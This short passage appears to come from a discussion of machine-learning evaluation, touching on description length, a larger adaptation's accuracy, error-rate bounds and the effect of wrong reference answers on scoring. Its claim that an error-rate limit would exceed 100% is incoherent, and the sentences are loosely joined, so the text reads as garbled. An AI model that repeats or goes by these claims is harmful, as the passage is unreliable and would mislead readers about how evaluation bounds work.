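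A model with a description this short may not be able to get a perfect score. The larger adaptation was more accurate on every task, and if a model needed millions of bits to solve every problem, the limit on its error rate would be above 100% on most of these data sets. The reference answers must also be correct, because if one is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong, and a model can get a perfect score only by learning the mistake, as with a flipped label.
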